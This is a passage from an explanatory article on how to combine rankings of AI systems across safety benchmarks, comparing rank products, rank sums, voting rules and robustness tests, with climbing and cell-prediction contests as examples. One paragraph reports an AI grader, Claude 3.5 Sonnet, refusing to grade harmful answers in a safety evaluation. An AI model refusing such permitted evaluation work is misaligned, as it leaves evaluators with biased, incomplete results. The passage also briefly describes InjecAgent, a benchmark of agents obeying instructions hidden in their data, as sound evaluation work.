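| B | 2 | 24 | 48 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 75 | 75 | 2 |
| C | 3.46 | 24 | 83 | 3 |
| D | 3.46 | 60 | 208 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 80 | 400 | 5 |

B wins comfortably, because A no longer gets credit twice for its strength against harmful requests. The weakness of the method is that someone has to decide how to group the metrics into families. An evaluator who split jailbreak resistance into one family for attacks by people and another for attacks by software could count it twice again.

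Lee and colleagues let the data decide. Their ranking method, BenchRank, gives each metric the weight

w = 1 / (1 + αρ)

where ρ is the sum of the metric's Spearman correlations with all the other metrics, ignoring minus signs, and α, normally 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose m metrics are exact copies of one another and unrelated to everything else. Each has a correlation of 1 with the m − 1 others, so its weight is 1/m, and the whole family has a total weight of 1, the same as one independent metric.

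For each pair of models, BenchRank then adds up the weighted margins on all metrics where the gap is large enough to count, and draws a link from the loser to the winner with a weight proportional to the total. PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for ordering web pages, turns these links into scores, giving a model more credit for beating a strong model than a weak one. BenchRank combines the scores from different datasets with a geometric mean.

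The weights can be used without the rest of the method. For the invented table, they are 26% for M4, 18% for M5, 16% for M6, 14% for M3, 13% for M1 and 12% for M2. Using them as exponents in a weighted geometric mean of the ranks puts B first with 2.13, C second with 2.30 and A third with 2.33.

This example also shows two problems. M3 loses weight mainly because its order is nearly the reverse of M1's and M2's, even though a metric that contradicts the others doesn't duplicate them. Its weight before scaling is 0.29, but would be 0.77 if only positive correlations counted. M4 gets the most weight because it hardly correlates with any other metric, and a test whose results were pure noise would get a high weight for the same reason.

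Halving or doubling α barely changed Lee and colleagues' own rankings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.99 against the originals. But those rankings compared engineering models, where some metrics, such as two measures of average error, nearly duplicate each other. Safety evaluators have better reason to define the families in advance, by what the tests measure, and to use correlations to look for overlaps that the definitions missed.

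### From scores to ranks

Suppose A refuses 99.1% of the jailbreak attempts used for M1 and B refuses 99.0%. A gets rank 1 and B gets rank 2, which doubles B's rank product. If the test has 1,000 prompts, the two systems differ by one prompt. Assuming independent errors, the standard error of the difference is about 0.43 percentage points, more than four times the gap. The evaluator would need about 72,000 prompts per system for a gap of 0.1 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

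If the evaluator instead treats M1 as a tie and gives both systems a rank of 1.5, the midpoint of places 1 and 2, A's product rises to 112.5 and B's falls to 72, so B wins instead of A. The overall winner therefore depends on a difference of one prompt in a thousand on M1.

Similarly, in the results of Sassella and colleagues, two models scored 99.4% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when allowed eight attempts per problem, and GPT-5 nano scored 98.8%. The difference is one problem, and the standard errors are 0.6 and 0.9 points. With midpoint ranks, the two leaders get 1.5 each and GPT-5 nano gets 3, twice as much.

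Repeating a measurement can also change the gap between models. In one of Lee and colleagues' rankings of 3D design models, the top two were 42% apart after one training run each, but only 0.4% apart when results were averaged over repeated runs.

Treating small gaps as ties is sensible, but a simple cutoff can make a consistent ranking impossible. Suppose gaps below 1.5 points count as ties and three systems score 99, 98 and 97. The system with 98 ties with both of the others, but 99 beats 97, so no set of places fits all three comparisons. Grades such as AILuminate's avoid this by sorting systems into fixed bands, though two nearly equal systems can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

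BenchRank avoids the problem by comparing models in pairs. It normally treats about the smallest 40% of gaps between models on each metric as ties. This share is not directly tied to measurement error, so the rule can discard real differences on a precise test and keep chance differences on a noisy one. Lee and colleagues recalculated their rankings 168 times with altered settings. The top model changed eight times, six of them after a change to the tie rule.

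Ties are common on *saturated* metrics, where many systems are at or near the maximum. Wang and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak prompt on 22 models, and 11 of them refused every request. The convention for ties then matters a great deal:

| Rank for the 11 tied systems | How to calculate it | Twelfth system's rank as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of the tied places | 12 |
| 4.9 | Geometric mean of places 1 to 11 | 2.4 |
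| 6 | Midpoint of places 1 to 11 | 2 |

Under the first convention, a system that let one request through could get a factor 12 times that of a system that let none through. The geometric mean suits a rank product best, because it keeps the product of the column's ranks the same as it would be without ties. A harder test is better still. When Wang and colleagues averaged the results of three jailbreak prompts, no model still had the maximum score.

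Missing results are the hardest to deal with, because they are rarely missing at random. Stanford CRFM used AI models to grade answers for harmfulness, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could grade only 72.8% of one weak model's answers on HarmBench, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text. Leaving out the ungraded answers would have made a harmful model look safer. (Stanford CRFM chose other models as graders.)

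Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. The share of usable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100%, and the score counts only those answers. A model with 38.7% usable answers that resisted 90% of the attacks in them could have a true resistance rate anywhere between 35% and 96%. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated each score in two other ways, counting every unusable answer as safe or counting every one as a successful attack.

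If a system has no results for a test, averaging over its remaining tests can favor it. GeoFLARE, a model for predicting airflow and similar physical fields, comes first in Lee and colleagues' pooled ranking for its task at every data size. But it was tested only on car aerodynamics, which its developers had designed it for, while most of its rivals were also tested on harder problems. Lee and colleagues warn readers to compare GeoFLARE with other models only on the tests they have in common.

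Suppose C's result on M4, honesty under pressure, were missing from the invented table. The evaluator could try C in every possible place on that metric. If C comes first, A wins with 75 to B's 96. If C comes second, third or fourth, B moves up to first on M4 and wins with 48 to A's 75. If C comes last, B wins with 48 to A's 60. C never wins, but its place on M4 determines whether A or B does. Dropping M4 would leave A first and dropping C would put B first, so the evaluator should run the missing test before publishing a winner.

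## Multiplying ranks compared with other ways of combining them

Even with the metrics and ranks fixed, the winner depends on the rule for combining the ranks. On the invented table, multiplying the ranks puts A first, with 75 to B's 96. Adding them gives A 16, B 13, C 17, D 20 and E 24, so B wins. The results differ because the two rules put different values on first and last places.

### What multiplying does to each place

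Multiplying ranks is a form of adding points, as Stinson and Stinson (2022), in *An analysis and critique of the scoring method used for sport climbing*, show. The natural logarithm, ln, turns a product into a sum, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. If one system has the ranks r1 to rk and another has the ranks q1 to qk, then

r1 × r2 × ... × rk < q1 × q2 × ... × qk

exactly when

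ln(r1) + ln(r2) + ... + ln(rk) < ln(q1) + ln(q2) + ... + ln(qk)

The rank product gives a system ln(r) penalty points for finishing in place r on a metric, while the rank sum gives it r points. Under both methods, the lowest total wins.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points under the rank product | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Points under the rank sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

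Moving from second place to first on one metric halves the rank product, and so does moving from 20th to tenth. Under the rank sum, the first move lowers the total by one point and the second lowers it by ten. The rank product therefore gives first places much more weight than the rank sum does.

Stinson and Stinson note that a first and a 20th place together count the same as a fourth and a fifth under the rank product (1 × 20 = 4 × 5), but only the same as a tenth and an 11th under the rank sum (1 + 20 = 10 + 11). This difference affected who reached the men's climbing final in Tokyo, for which the top eight of 20 climbers qualified. Bassa Mawem came first in speed, 18th in bouldering and 20th in lead. He qualified in seventh place by rank product, but would have been 17th by rank sum. Jan Hojer came 11th, ninth and ninth in the same events. He missed the final in 12th place, but would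 have been eighth by rank sum.

Stinson and Stinson think that multiplying ranks undervalues good all-round climbers, which seems contrary to the purpose of a combined event. They also think that adding ranks undervalues first places, because it treats a first and a third as no better than two seconds. Their compromise is to add the square roots of the ranks. A first and a 20th then total 5.472, almost the same as a seventh and an eighth, which total 5.474.

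Other sports have made similar compromises. Olympic sailing in 1968 scored first place as 0 points, second as 3 and third as 5.7, so a first and a third (5.7 points) narrowly beat two second places (6 points).

The square root is one of a family of rules that add r^p, the rank raised to some power p. A power of 1 gives the rank sum, and as p shrinks toward 0 the order becomes that of the rank product. On the invented table, the square root (p = 0.5) puts B first, with 8.80 to A's 9.20. B still wins at p = 0.16, but A wins at p = 0.15. A therefore wins only if the rule is very close to the rank product or favors first places even more.

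### A winner that loses to every rival

A stronger preference for first places can produce a strange winner. Suppose three new systems, also called A, B and C, take 13 tests with these results:

| Number of metrics | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

A is first on six metrics and last on seven. B has four firsts, five seconds and four thirds, and C has three firsts, eight seconds and two thirds. The totals are:

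| System | Rank product | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3^7 = 2,187 | 27 |
| B | 2^5 × 3^4 = 2,592 | 26 |
| C | 2^8 × 3^2 = 2,304 | 25 |

A wins by rank product but comes last by rank sum. B and C each beat it on seven of the 13 metrics.

Voting theorists call a candidate that loses to every rival in this way a *Condorcet loser*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda noticed that an election that counts only first choices can elect such a candidate when two stronger ones split the vote. As a remedy, Borda proposed giving points for every place in equal steps, which produces the same order as the rank sum.

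The rank product, the rank sum and a count of first places are all *positional rules*, which award a fixed number of points for each place and add them up. On a leaderboard, each metric's ranking counts as one vote. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976), in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*, proved that Borda's rule is the only positional rule that can never elect a Condorcet loser. Every other positional rule, including the square-root compromise, elects one for some set of votes.

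*Another perspective on Borda's paradox* (Diss and Tlidi, 2016) points out that the theorem needs a sufficiently large number of voters. For the rank product, that number is small. The minimum is 13 metrics with three systems, and seven metrics are enough with five. In the five-system case, a system with three first places and four last places has a product of 625, and its four rivals can share the other places so that each has a product of at least 720.

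Such results are rare when votes are random. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) cites probabilities for 101 voters and three candidates, with 1 point for first place and 0 for last. When a Condorcet loser exists, it wins 4.7% of the time if second place earns 0 points, 0.5% with 0.3 points, and 0.1% with 0.4 points. The rank product gives second place 1 − ln(2)/ln(3) = 0.37 points on this scale, so a Condorcet loser would win between 0.1% and 0.5% of the time.

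Systems that rank high on refusing harmful requests tend to rank low on complying with harmless ones, so profiles full of first and last places are more likely with safety metrics than with random votes.

Rules closer to Borda's are safer on average, but not in every case. Doi and Nakamura proved that for any two different positional rules other than Borda's, there is a set of votes where only the first elects the Condorcet loser and another set where only the second does. Replacing the rank product with the square-root rule would therefore prevent some bad results and cause a few others.

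System A in the 13-metric example has an even more serious defect, because it ranks last on more than half of the metrics. Llamazares and Peña, in *Scoring rules and social choice properties*, give a simple test for whether a positional rule can elect such a candidate. If the points are scaled so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, a rule whose points for all n places add up to at least n/2 can never elect one. Borda's rule always totals exactly n/2. With three systems, the rank product totals 1 + 0.37 + 0 = 1.37, which is below 1.5, and it also falls short for every larger number of systems. Many other rules fall short too. For example, Formula One's 2013 points for 22 drivers added up to 4.04 on this scale, when the threshold was 11.

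The problem gets worse as the field grows. Suppose a system is first on some metrics and last on all the others, while its rivals share the remaining places evenly. It wins as long as its share of last places is below these limits:

| Number of systems | Rank sum | Sum of square roots | Rank product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| 20 | 50% | 60% | 71% |

Under the rank product, a system can come first while ranking last on a share of the metrics up to ln(n!) / (n × ln(n)), where n is the number of systems and n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n. With 20 systems, this limit is just over 70%. Multiplying ranks is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so last place among 20 adds only 3.0 points to a system's score, while tenth place adds 2.3 to a rival's.

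The rank sum can reject a system that is best on most metrics. Suppose A ranks first, B second and C third on three metrics, while B ranks first, C second and A third on two others. B wins with a rank sum of 8, against 9 for A. The rank product has the same fault, and here it also gives B 8 and A 9. According to Llamazares and Peña, the only positional rule that always elects a candidate with a majority of first places is the one that counts only first places.

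### Other rules for combining results

An evaluator has many alternatives to adding or multiplying ranks. These are the main ones:

| Rule | How it works | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | (s1 + s2 + ... + sk) / k, where s1 to sk are the scores | The scores share a scale, and the size of the gaps matters |
| Mean win rate | The share of rivals that a system beats on a metric, averaged over all metrics | Estimating how a system would do against a random rival on a random metric |
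| Harmonic mean rank | k / (1/r1 + 1/r2 + ... + 1/rk) | Finding systems that are sometimes excellent |
| Worst rank | The largest of r1 to rk | A single weakness could rule a system out |
| Pairwise majority | One system beats another if it is ahead on more metrics | Deciding whether to replace one system with another |
| Kemeny consensus | The order that has the fewest disagreements with the metrics, over all pairs of systems | Finding one order that represents all the metrics as closely as possible |
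| Distance to the optimal score | 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2), where x and y are two scores from 0 to 1 | Rewarding balance between two goals |

Without ties, mean win rate gives the same order as the rank sum, so publishing both rankings adds no information. On a metric with n systems, a system with rank r beats n − r of its n − 1 rivals. Averaged over all metrics, its win rate is (n − average rank) / (n − 1), which rises as the average rank falls.

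Pairwise majority does not always produce an order. If one metric ranks three systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two metrics to one. *Copeland's rule* deals with such cycles by scoring each system as the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. In this cycle every system scores 0, so all three tie.

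Kemeny consensus always finds at least one order, and because it minimizes disagreements over pairs, the result has the highest possible average Kendall's tau with the metrics. But it can require too much calculation. Five systems have only 120 possible orders, but 20 have about 2.4 × 10^18, and no known method stays fast as the number of systems grows. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a set of eight voting rules for AI benchmarks, leaves it out for this reason.

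The rules that need only ranks give these results for the five invented systems:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of first places | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Harmonic mean rank | 1.61 | 2.12 | 2.25 | 2.54 | 2.86 | A |
| Rank product | 75 | 96 | 288 | 720 | 2000 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 9.20 | 8.80 | 9.88 | 10.70 | 11.71 | B |
| Rank sum | 16 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 24 | B |
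| Mean win rate | 58% | 71% | 54% | 42% | 25% | B |
| Worst rank | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | B |
| Copeland's rule | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −4 | B |

A wins under the rules that reward first places most, and B wins under the rest. B has no first places, so it comes last when they are counted. A and B tie under pairwise majority, since each is ahead on three metrics. B comes first under Copeland's rule only because it beats D, while A ties with D. A and B also tie under Kemeny consensus, because the orders A, B, C, D, E and B, A, C, D, E each agree with the metrics on 41 of 60 comparisons.

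C, D and E come third, fourth and fifth under most of the rules, so the choice of rule mainly affects the order of the top two systems.

### Balance means something different for scores

The names of some rules are misleading because the same kind of mean has opposite effects on scores and ranks. A geometric mean gives small numbers more influence than an ordinary average does. When a high score is good, the small numbers are the failures, so multiplying scores penalizes uneven performance. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, below the 0.5 that two scores of 0.5 would earn. When a low rank is good, the small numbers are the successes, so multiplying ranks rewards uneven performance. Ranks of 1 and 9 have a geometric mean of 3, which beats the 5 that two ranks of 5 would earn.

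Shevchenko, Zholobov and colleagues (2024), in *From Variability to Stability*, show how heavily a harmonic mean of scores can penalize very low scores. They compared 11 algorithms for recommending products or films on 30 data sets. One algorithm, SLIM, came sixth by mean score but tenth by the harmonic mean of its scores, which was 0.003. A harmonic mean is never lower than the smallest number in it, so SLIM must have scored almost zero on at least one data set. With a harmonic mean of ranks, good results elsewhere could have made up for that failure.

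The distance rule also works on scores, and its designers wanted it to reward balance. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 language models on safety and capability by each model's distance from the ideal point, where both scores are 1. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has the same average as one with 0.7 on both, but the distance rule gives the first system 0.64 and the second 0.70.

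It also changes which improvement raises the result most. Raising the lopsided system's 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.069 to its result, while raising its 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.007. A developer who wants a higher rank therefore gains more by improving the weaker score.

This is a sensible incentive, but the rule does not set a minimum for safety. A model with a safety score of 0.5 and perfect capability gets 0.646, so it beats a model that scores 0.64 on both. Capability makes up for a much lower safety score, which is another reason to keep safety and capability separate. Like the mean score, the rule needs the metrics to be on a common scale.

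The same idea can work on ranks if the evaluator measures how far each system is from ranking first on every metric. The root mean square of r − 1 is 1.22 for B, 2.12 for C and 2.45 for A. A drops to third because squaring gives its two last places a lot of weight.

### How much the choice matters on real benchmarks

When one competitor is clearly better than the rest, the choice of rule may not affect who wins. Shevchenko and colleagues tried eight rules, including the mean rank, the mean score and Copeland's rule, and an algorithm named EASE won under all of them. Four different algorithms came second, depending on the rule.

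Rofin and colleagues found less agreement on two sets of language tasks. On the older set, GLUE, with 30 systems, all their rules gave the same winner. On its successor, SuperGLUE, with 22 systems, the mean score and Borda's rule ranked the same system first, but Copeland's rule, the number of first places and the *Dowdall rule* did not rank it first. The Dowdall rule gives 1/r points for place r, which produces the same order as the harmonic mean rank.

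The biggest change on GLUE was in the rank of the human test-takers, who rose by up to 13 places when another rule replaced the mean score. The Dowdall rule put them second because they were the best on several tasks. A claim that AI has overtaken people on a benchmark can therefore depend on how the benchmark combines its task scores.

Some rules are also poor at ordering a whole field. Counting first places left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied, and a rule called *minimax*, which judges each system by its worst pairwise defeat, left 21 tied. Borda's rule and the Dowdall rule left none. Minimax was also the least stable of the rules that Shevchenko and colleagues tried. They ranked the algorithms on 100 pairs of random sets of five data sets and measured how well the two orders in each pair agreed. The average Spearman correlation was 0.83 for mean ranks, 0.72 for mean scores and 0.53 for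 minimax. (They did not test the rank product.)

### Specialists and systems that never excel

The case for multiplying ranks is strongest when the rank sum favors mediocre models. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in TabArena, a benchmark that compares how well 27 models make predictions from tables of data, using 51 data sets. The paper added an imaginary model that ranked sixth on every data set. This model came first by average rank and by Elo, a rating system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. Every real model did badly enough on some data sets that its average rank was worse than sixth.

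They then added a model that ranked either first or last on every data set. Even when it ranked first on more than half of them, it stayed outside the top ten on all of TabArena's five main measures except the harmonic mean rank.

The rank product was not among the five, but it is easy to work out how it would treat these two imaginary models. In a field of 28, the specialist has to be first on this share of the data sets to beat the model that is always sixth:

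| Rule | Share of first places needed |
|---|---|
| Average rank | 81% |
| Rank product | 46% |
| Harmonic mean rank | 14% |

Average rank makes it very hard for a specialist to rank well overall. The harmonic mean rank makes it very easy, since a model could be the worst on 86% of the data sets and still beat one that is always sixth. The rank product falls between them, but it still places a model that fails completely on half of the data sets above the one that is always sixth.

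Tschalzev and colleagues do not want to replace average ranks with a rule that is kinder to specialists. They suggest publishing separate counts beside the usual ranking. One is the number of data sets on which a model is *irreplaceable*, meaning that it is the best and a statistical test separates it from every other model. Another is the number on which it does significantly worse than the median model, the one in the middle of the order. A third counts the data sets on which no model is significantly better, so that a model gets credit for sharing the top position. (This count is generous when data are scarce, because a test may miss a real difference.)

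The counts show differences between models that would be lost in an average. RealMLP rarely does badly and was first on TabArena when the benchmark came out, but it is not irreplaceable on any data set and reaches the top level on only two. CatBoost fails on many data sets but is irreplaceable on a few. Nine of the 27 models are irreplaceable on at least one data set.

CatBoost's profile can be more valuable to someone developing new methods, because it shows that a method can do something others cannot. Average ranks also give developers a poor incentive. Tschalzev and colleagues warn that someone could copy the best open model, make a few random changes and get a high place without contributing anything new. A rule that favors first places helps, but the separate count of irreplaceable results addresses the problem more directly. Biologists drawing up a shortlist of genes are in a similar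 position to method developers.

The rank sum is the better rule for a clinic that has to choose one system for all its patients, because a few first places don't make up for serious weaknesses when patients are involved. The rank sum tends to reward systems that never excel, but the clinic loses little by choosing a system that is always second. If the clinic could use a different system for each task, it wouldn't need a combined ranking. It could look up the best system on the metric that matters for each task.

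Safety is another reason to prefer consistency, because people who want to misuse a system can look for its weakest point and attack it, and strong results elsewhere may not help. This is a reason to consider the worst rank as well as the sum. But ranks only compare systems with one another, however they are combined, so the clinic also needs a minimum score for each metric.

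## Testing whether the winner depends on the metric set

A system keeps first place under every possible metric set only if it ranks first on every metric. A set can contain a single metric, so a system that comes second on one metric loses when that metric is used alone. None of the five invented systems ranks first on every metric. A ranks first on M1, M2 and M6, E on M3, C on M4 and D on M5.

Hardly any real winner passes either. It is more useful to test how far the metric set can change before the winner does, considering only sets that someone could reasonably defend. Nobody would defend a safety ranking based on science knowledge alone, but many evaluators would leave science knowledge out, and that change is enough to move A out of first place.

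### The flip rule

Adding a metric multiplies each system's rank product by its rank on that metric. A has a product of 75 and B has 96. If A ranks a on the new metric and B ranks b, B moves ahead when 75a > 96b, which is the same as

a/b > 96/75 = 1.28

On a logarithmic scale, A leads B by ln(96/75) = 0.247. If A ranks a-th and B ranks b-th on the new metric, their order reverses when ln(a/b) is larger than this lead, or equivalently when a/b is larger than 1.28. Fourth place for A and third for B is therefore enough, since 4/3 is about 1.33, but fifth and fourth are not, since 5/4 is 1.25.

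Two systems can take different places among five in 20 ways, and B is ahead in ten of them. Nine of those ten reverse the order of A and B, so a new metric that ranked the systems at random would put B ahead of A 45% of the time. (C can also overtake both. If C ranks first on the new metric and A and B take the last two places, C wins with 288.)

Removing a metric divides each product by the system's rank on it. Each metric contributes ln(b/a) to A's lead, and A falls behind B when the evaluator removes a metric that contributes more than 0.247:

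| Metric removed | Its contribution to A's lead | Order without it | Kendall's tau with the full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.69 | B, A, C, D, E | 0.8 |
| M2 | 0.69 | B, C, A, D, E | 0.6 |
| M3 | −0.92 | A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 |
| M4 | −0.92 | A, B, D, C, E | 0.8 |
| M5 | −0.41 | A, B, C, E, D | 0.8 |
| M6 | 1.10 | B, A, C and D tied, E | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to 0.247 before rounding. M1, M2 and M6 each contribute much more than that, so removing any one of them puts B first. M3, M4 and M5 count against A, so removing any one of them widens A's lead. Changing a metric's weight can also change the winner. M6 contributes 1.10, so cutting its weight by 23% is enough to put B first.

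With n systems, two ranks on one metric can differ by at most a factor of n. So if the runner-up's product is more than n times the winner's, adding or removing any one metric cannot change the winner. If it is more than n² times the winner's, adding or removing any two metrics cannot change the winner either. For A to pass this test for one metric, B's product would have to be above 375. The test is strict, and a winner that fails it may still stay first after many changes, but it requires only the two lowest products and the number of systems.

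### How many metric sets A wins

The table above is a *leave-one-metric-out test*, and A and B win three removals each. Removing two metrics instead leaves 15 possible sets of four. A wins nine of them, B wins three, C wins one, and B and C tie for first in the other two. With six metrics, it is practical to try every set:

| Metrics in the set | Number of sets | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins | E wins | Tie for first |
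|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All sizes | 63 | 31 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A wins 31 of the 63 sets, almost twice as many as B. But this count weights strange and sensible sets equally. A wins nine of the four-metric sets, and all nine leave out M3 or M4, the two metrics on which A comes last.

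Suppose every acceptable set must cover compliance with harmless requests, honesty and bias, and include at least one test with harmful requests. The evaluator can still use M1, M2 or both, and can include or omit science knowledge, which makes six sets. B wins five of them, and A wins only the full set used in the original table. B also wins if M1 and M2 share one vote as a metric family. A's case is therefore much weaker than it looks from the 31 wins.

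Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since 30 metrics have more than a billion possible sets. The evaluator can use *bootstrapping* instead, which means randomly drawing as many metrics as the original set has, allowing repeats, then recomputing the ranking, and doing this thousands of times. For the invented table there are 6^6 = 46,656 equally likely draws, and A finishes ahead of B in 25,693 of them, or 55%. This figure describes only how fragile A's lead is, not the chance that A is safer, because the evaluator did not pick the six metrics at random.

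An evaluator can resample test cases in the same way to check whether the same system would win on a new batch. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) did this for medical imaging contests. In some contests, the winner was significantly better than the runner-up, but the ranking changed a lot from one resample to the next. In others, the ranking was stable even though the winner was not significantly better. A significance test between the top two therefore can't replace resampling.

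### What Kendall's tau leaves out

Kendall's tau shows how far a ranking moved. Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten has switched. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) re-scored 11 teams in a competition for AI agents, using many alternative settings of the scoring formula. The average tau with the official ranking was 0.61, so about 11 of the 55 pairs of teams changed order on average. Most of the movement came from one term in the formula that was on a different scale from the rest. Its effect on the final score ranged from very small at a low setting to dominant at a high one.

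Tau does not show where in the ranking the changes happened. In the invented table, removing either M1 or M4 gives a tau of 0.8, but removing M1 swaps first and second place, while removing M4 swaps third and fourth. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares datasets for training language models by their average result on 11 tasks. Leaving out one task at a time gave Spearman correlations of 0.900 to 1.000 with the full ranking, with a median of 1.000, yet one omission moved the dataset MixtureVitae from fourth to seventh. An evaluator who reports tau should also say whether the winner changed.

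### Why one metric at a time may be too few

Overlapping metrics can make the leave-one-metric-out test far too easy to pass. Suppose the invented table had the four extra copies of M1 that lowered A's p-value earlier. A's product would still be 75, and B's would be 1,536. A would stay far ahead whichever one of the ten metrics the evaluator removed, so it would pass the test. If the evaluator removed M2 and all five versions of M1, A would drop to fourth, with a product of 75 against 24 each for B and C and 60 for D.

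Gul and Bhat (2026) run this kind of test in *When Metrics Disagree* by removing a whole metric family at a time. They study models that fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about how things are related. To measure agreement before and after a removal, they average the absolute values of three correlations, one of which is Kendall's tau. Taking the absolute value drops the minus sign, so a completely reversed ranking, which has a tau of −1, counts as perfect agreement. They also count how many places each model moves, which partly makes up for this problem, but a leaderboard should keep the minus sign.

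Even metrics computed from the same predictions can disagree badly. In the results that Gul and Bhat collected for the WN18 data set, a model called ComplEx ranks last of 20 on the average position of the right answer in its list of guesses, but fourth on the share of questions where its first guess is right. A few right answers very far down the list can make the average position much worse without much affecting the share of correct first guesses.

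### The Tokyo climbing finals

The men's climbing final at the Tokyo Olympics had only three metrics, and two of the three possible removals change the winner. Stinson and Stinson list the ranks of the seven men who competed. (Bassa Mawem had also qualified, but he had injured himself in the previous round.)

| Climber | Speed | Bouldering | Lead | Rank product | Without speed | Without bouldering | Without lead | Rank sum |
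|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginés López | 1 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 28 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Coleman | 6 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Schubert | 7 | 5 | 1 | 35 | 5 | 7 | 35 | 13 |
| Narasaki | 2 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Mickaël Mawem | 3 | 2 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 21 | 6 | 12 |
| Ondra | 4 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Duffy | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 12 |

Alberto Ginés López won gold with a rank product of 28 (1 × 7 × 4), placing first in speed, last of seven in bouldering and fourth in lead. Without speed, he would have finished last, and Coleman and Schubert would have tied for first. Without bouldering, he would still have won. Without lead, he would have finished fourth, behind a three-way tie. All three medalists had won one of the disciplines.

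Adding the ranks makes Tomoa Narasaki the winner with 11. Five climbers, including Ginés López, tie on 12, and Jakob Schubert, who won the bronze medal, comes last with 13. The square-root compromise also puts Narasaki first, with 5.60 to Ginés López's 5.65.

Leaving out speed was a realistic alternative. Many climbers objected to it because it had little in common with the other two disciplines, and it was included largely because the International Olympic Committee allowed only one set of medals for men and one for women. Speed became a separate event at the 2024 Games in Paris. Ginés López was known as a lead climber, so even people who knew the sport well could have expected him to do best in a discipline other than speed.

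The women's final used the same rule and the same disciplines, but its winner was much more secure. Janja Garnbret came fifth in speed and first in both bouldering and lead, for a product of 5. Miho Nonaka was second with 45, nine times as much. In a field of eight, one discipline can change the ratio between two climbers' products by at most a factor of eight, so adding or removing any single discipline would still have left Garnbret first. She also wins by rank sum, 7 to 11. Removing both bouldering and lead would have made Aleksandra Mirosław the winner, because she won speed.

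Correlation between disciplines affects who wins even when every discipline counts equally. In *An Examination of Olympic Sport Climbing Competition Format and Scoring System*, Nguyen, Butler and Matthews (2022) ran 10,000 simulations of climbing rounds at each of five levels of correlation between bouldering and lead. They assumed that speed was independent of both. The stronger the correlation, the less a first place in speed helped a climber. When bouldering and lead gave identical rankings, the winner of speed had a 20.5% chance of gold in the final, compared with 90.3% for the climber who won both bouldering and lead.

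In the extreme case where bouldering and lead rank the climbers identically, they act as one metric with double weight, as M1 and M2 nearly do on the invented leaderboard, and a speed specialist has to overcome that double weight. The rankings agreed less in the real women's event, where Kendall's tau between bouldering and lead was 0.526 in qualification and only 0.214 in the final. When Nguyen and colleagues used these values, a finalist who won any one discipline had an 84.8% chance of a medal.

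### Two prizes for predicting cells

The Virtual Cell Challenge had two prizes of $100,000 for the same task, and different teams won them. Contestants had to predict how gene activity in human stem cells changes when experimenters turn down one gene. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 300 teams made final submissions. The main ranking used three metrics: how well the predictions distinguish one gene's effects from another's, whether they identify the right set of affected genes, and their average error over all genes. A team from BioMap Research won this ranking.

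For the other award, the Generalist Prize, the organizers took the 50 final entries that scored best on the three original metrics and ranked them on seven metrics, those three plus four more. Altos Labs had the best average rank and won.

In practice, only two of the three official metrics influenced who won the main ranking. Almost every model did worse than a simple baseline on average error, and the rules did not penalize this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. The second-place team noticed that distinguishing genes' effects carried about twice as much weight as identifying the affected genes, and designed its entry accordingly.

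For the Generalist Prize, the Arc Institute added four metrics and also changed the combining rule, using average ranks where the main ranking combined scores. Average ranks favor consistent entries, so Altos Labs may have benefited from the rule, the metrics or both. To separate the two effects, someone would have to rank the same 50 entries by average rank on the original three metrics, and by combined scores on all seven.

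### Why some winners survive

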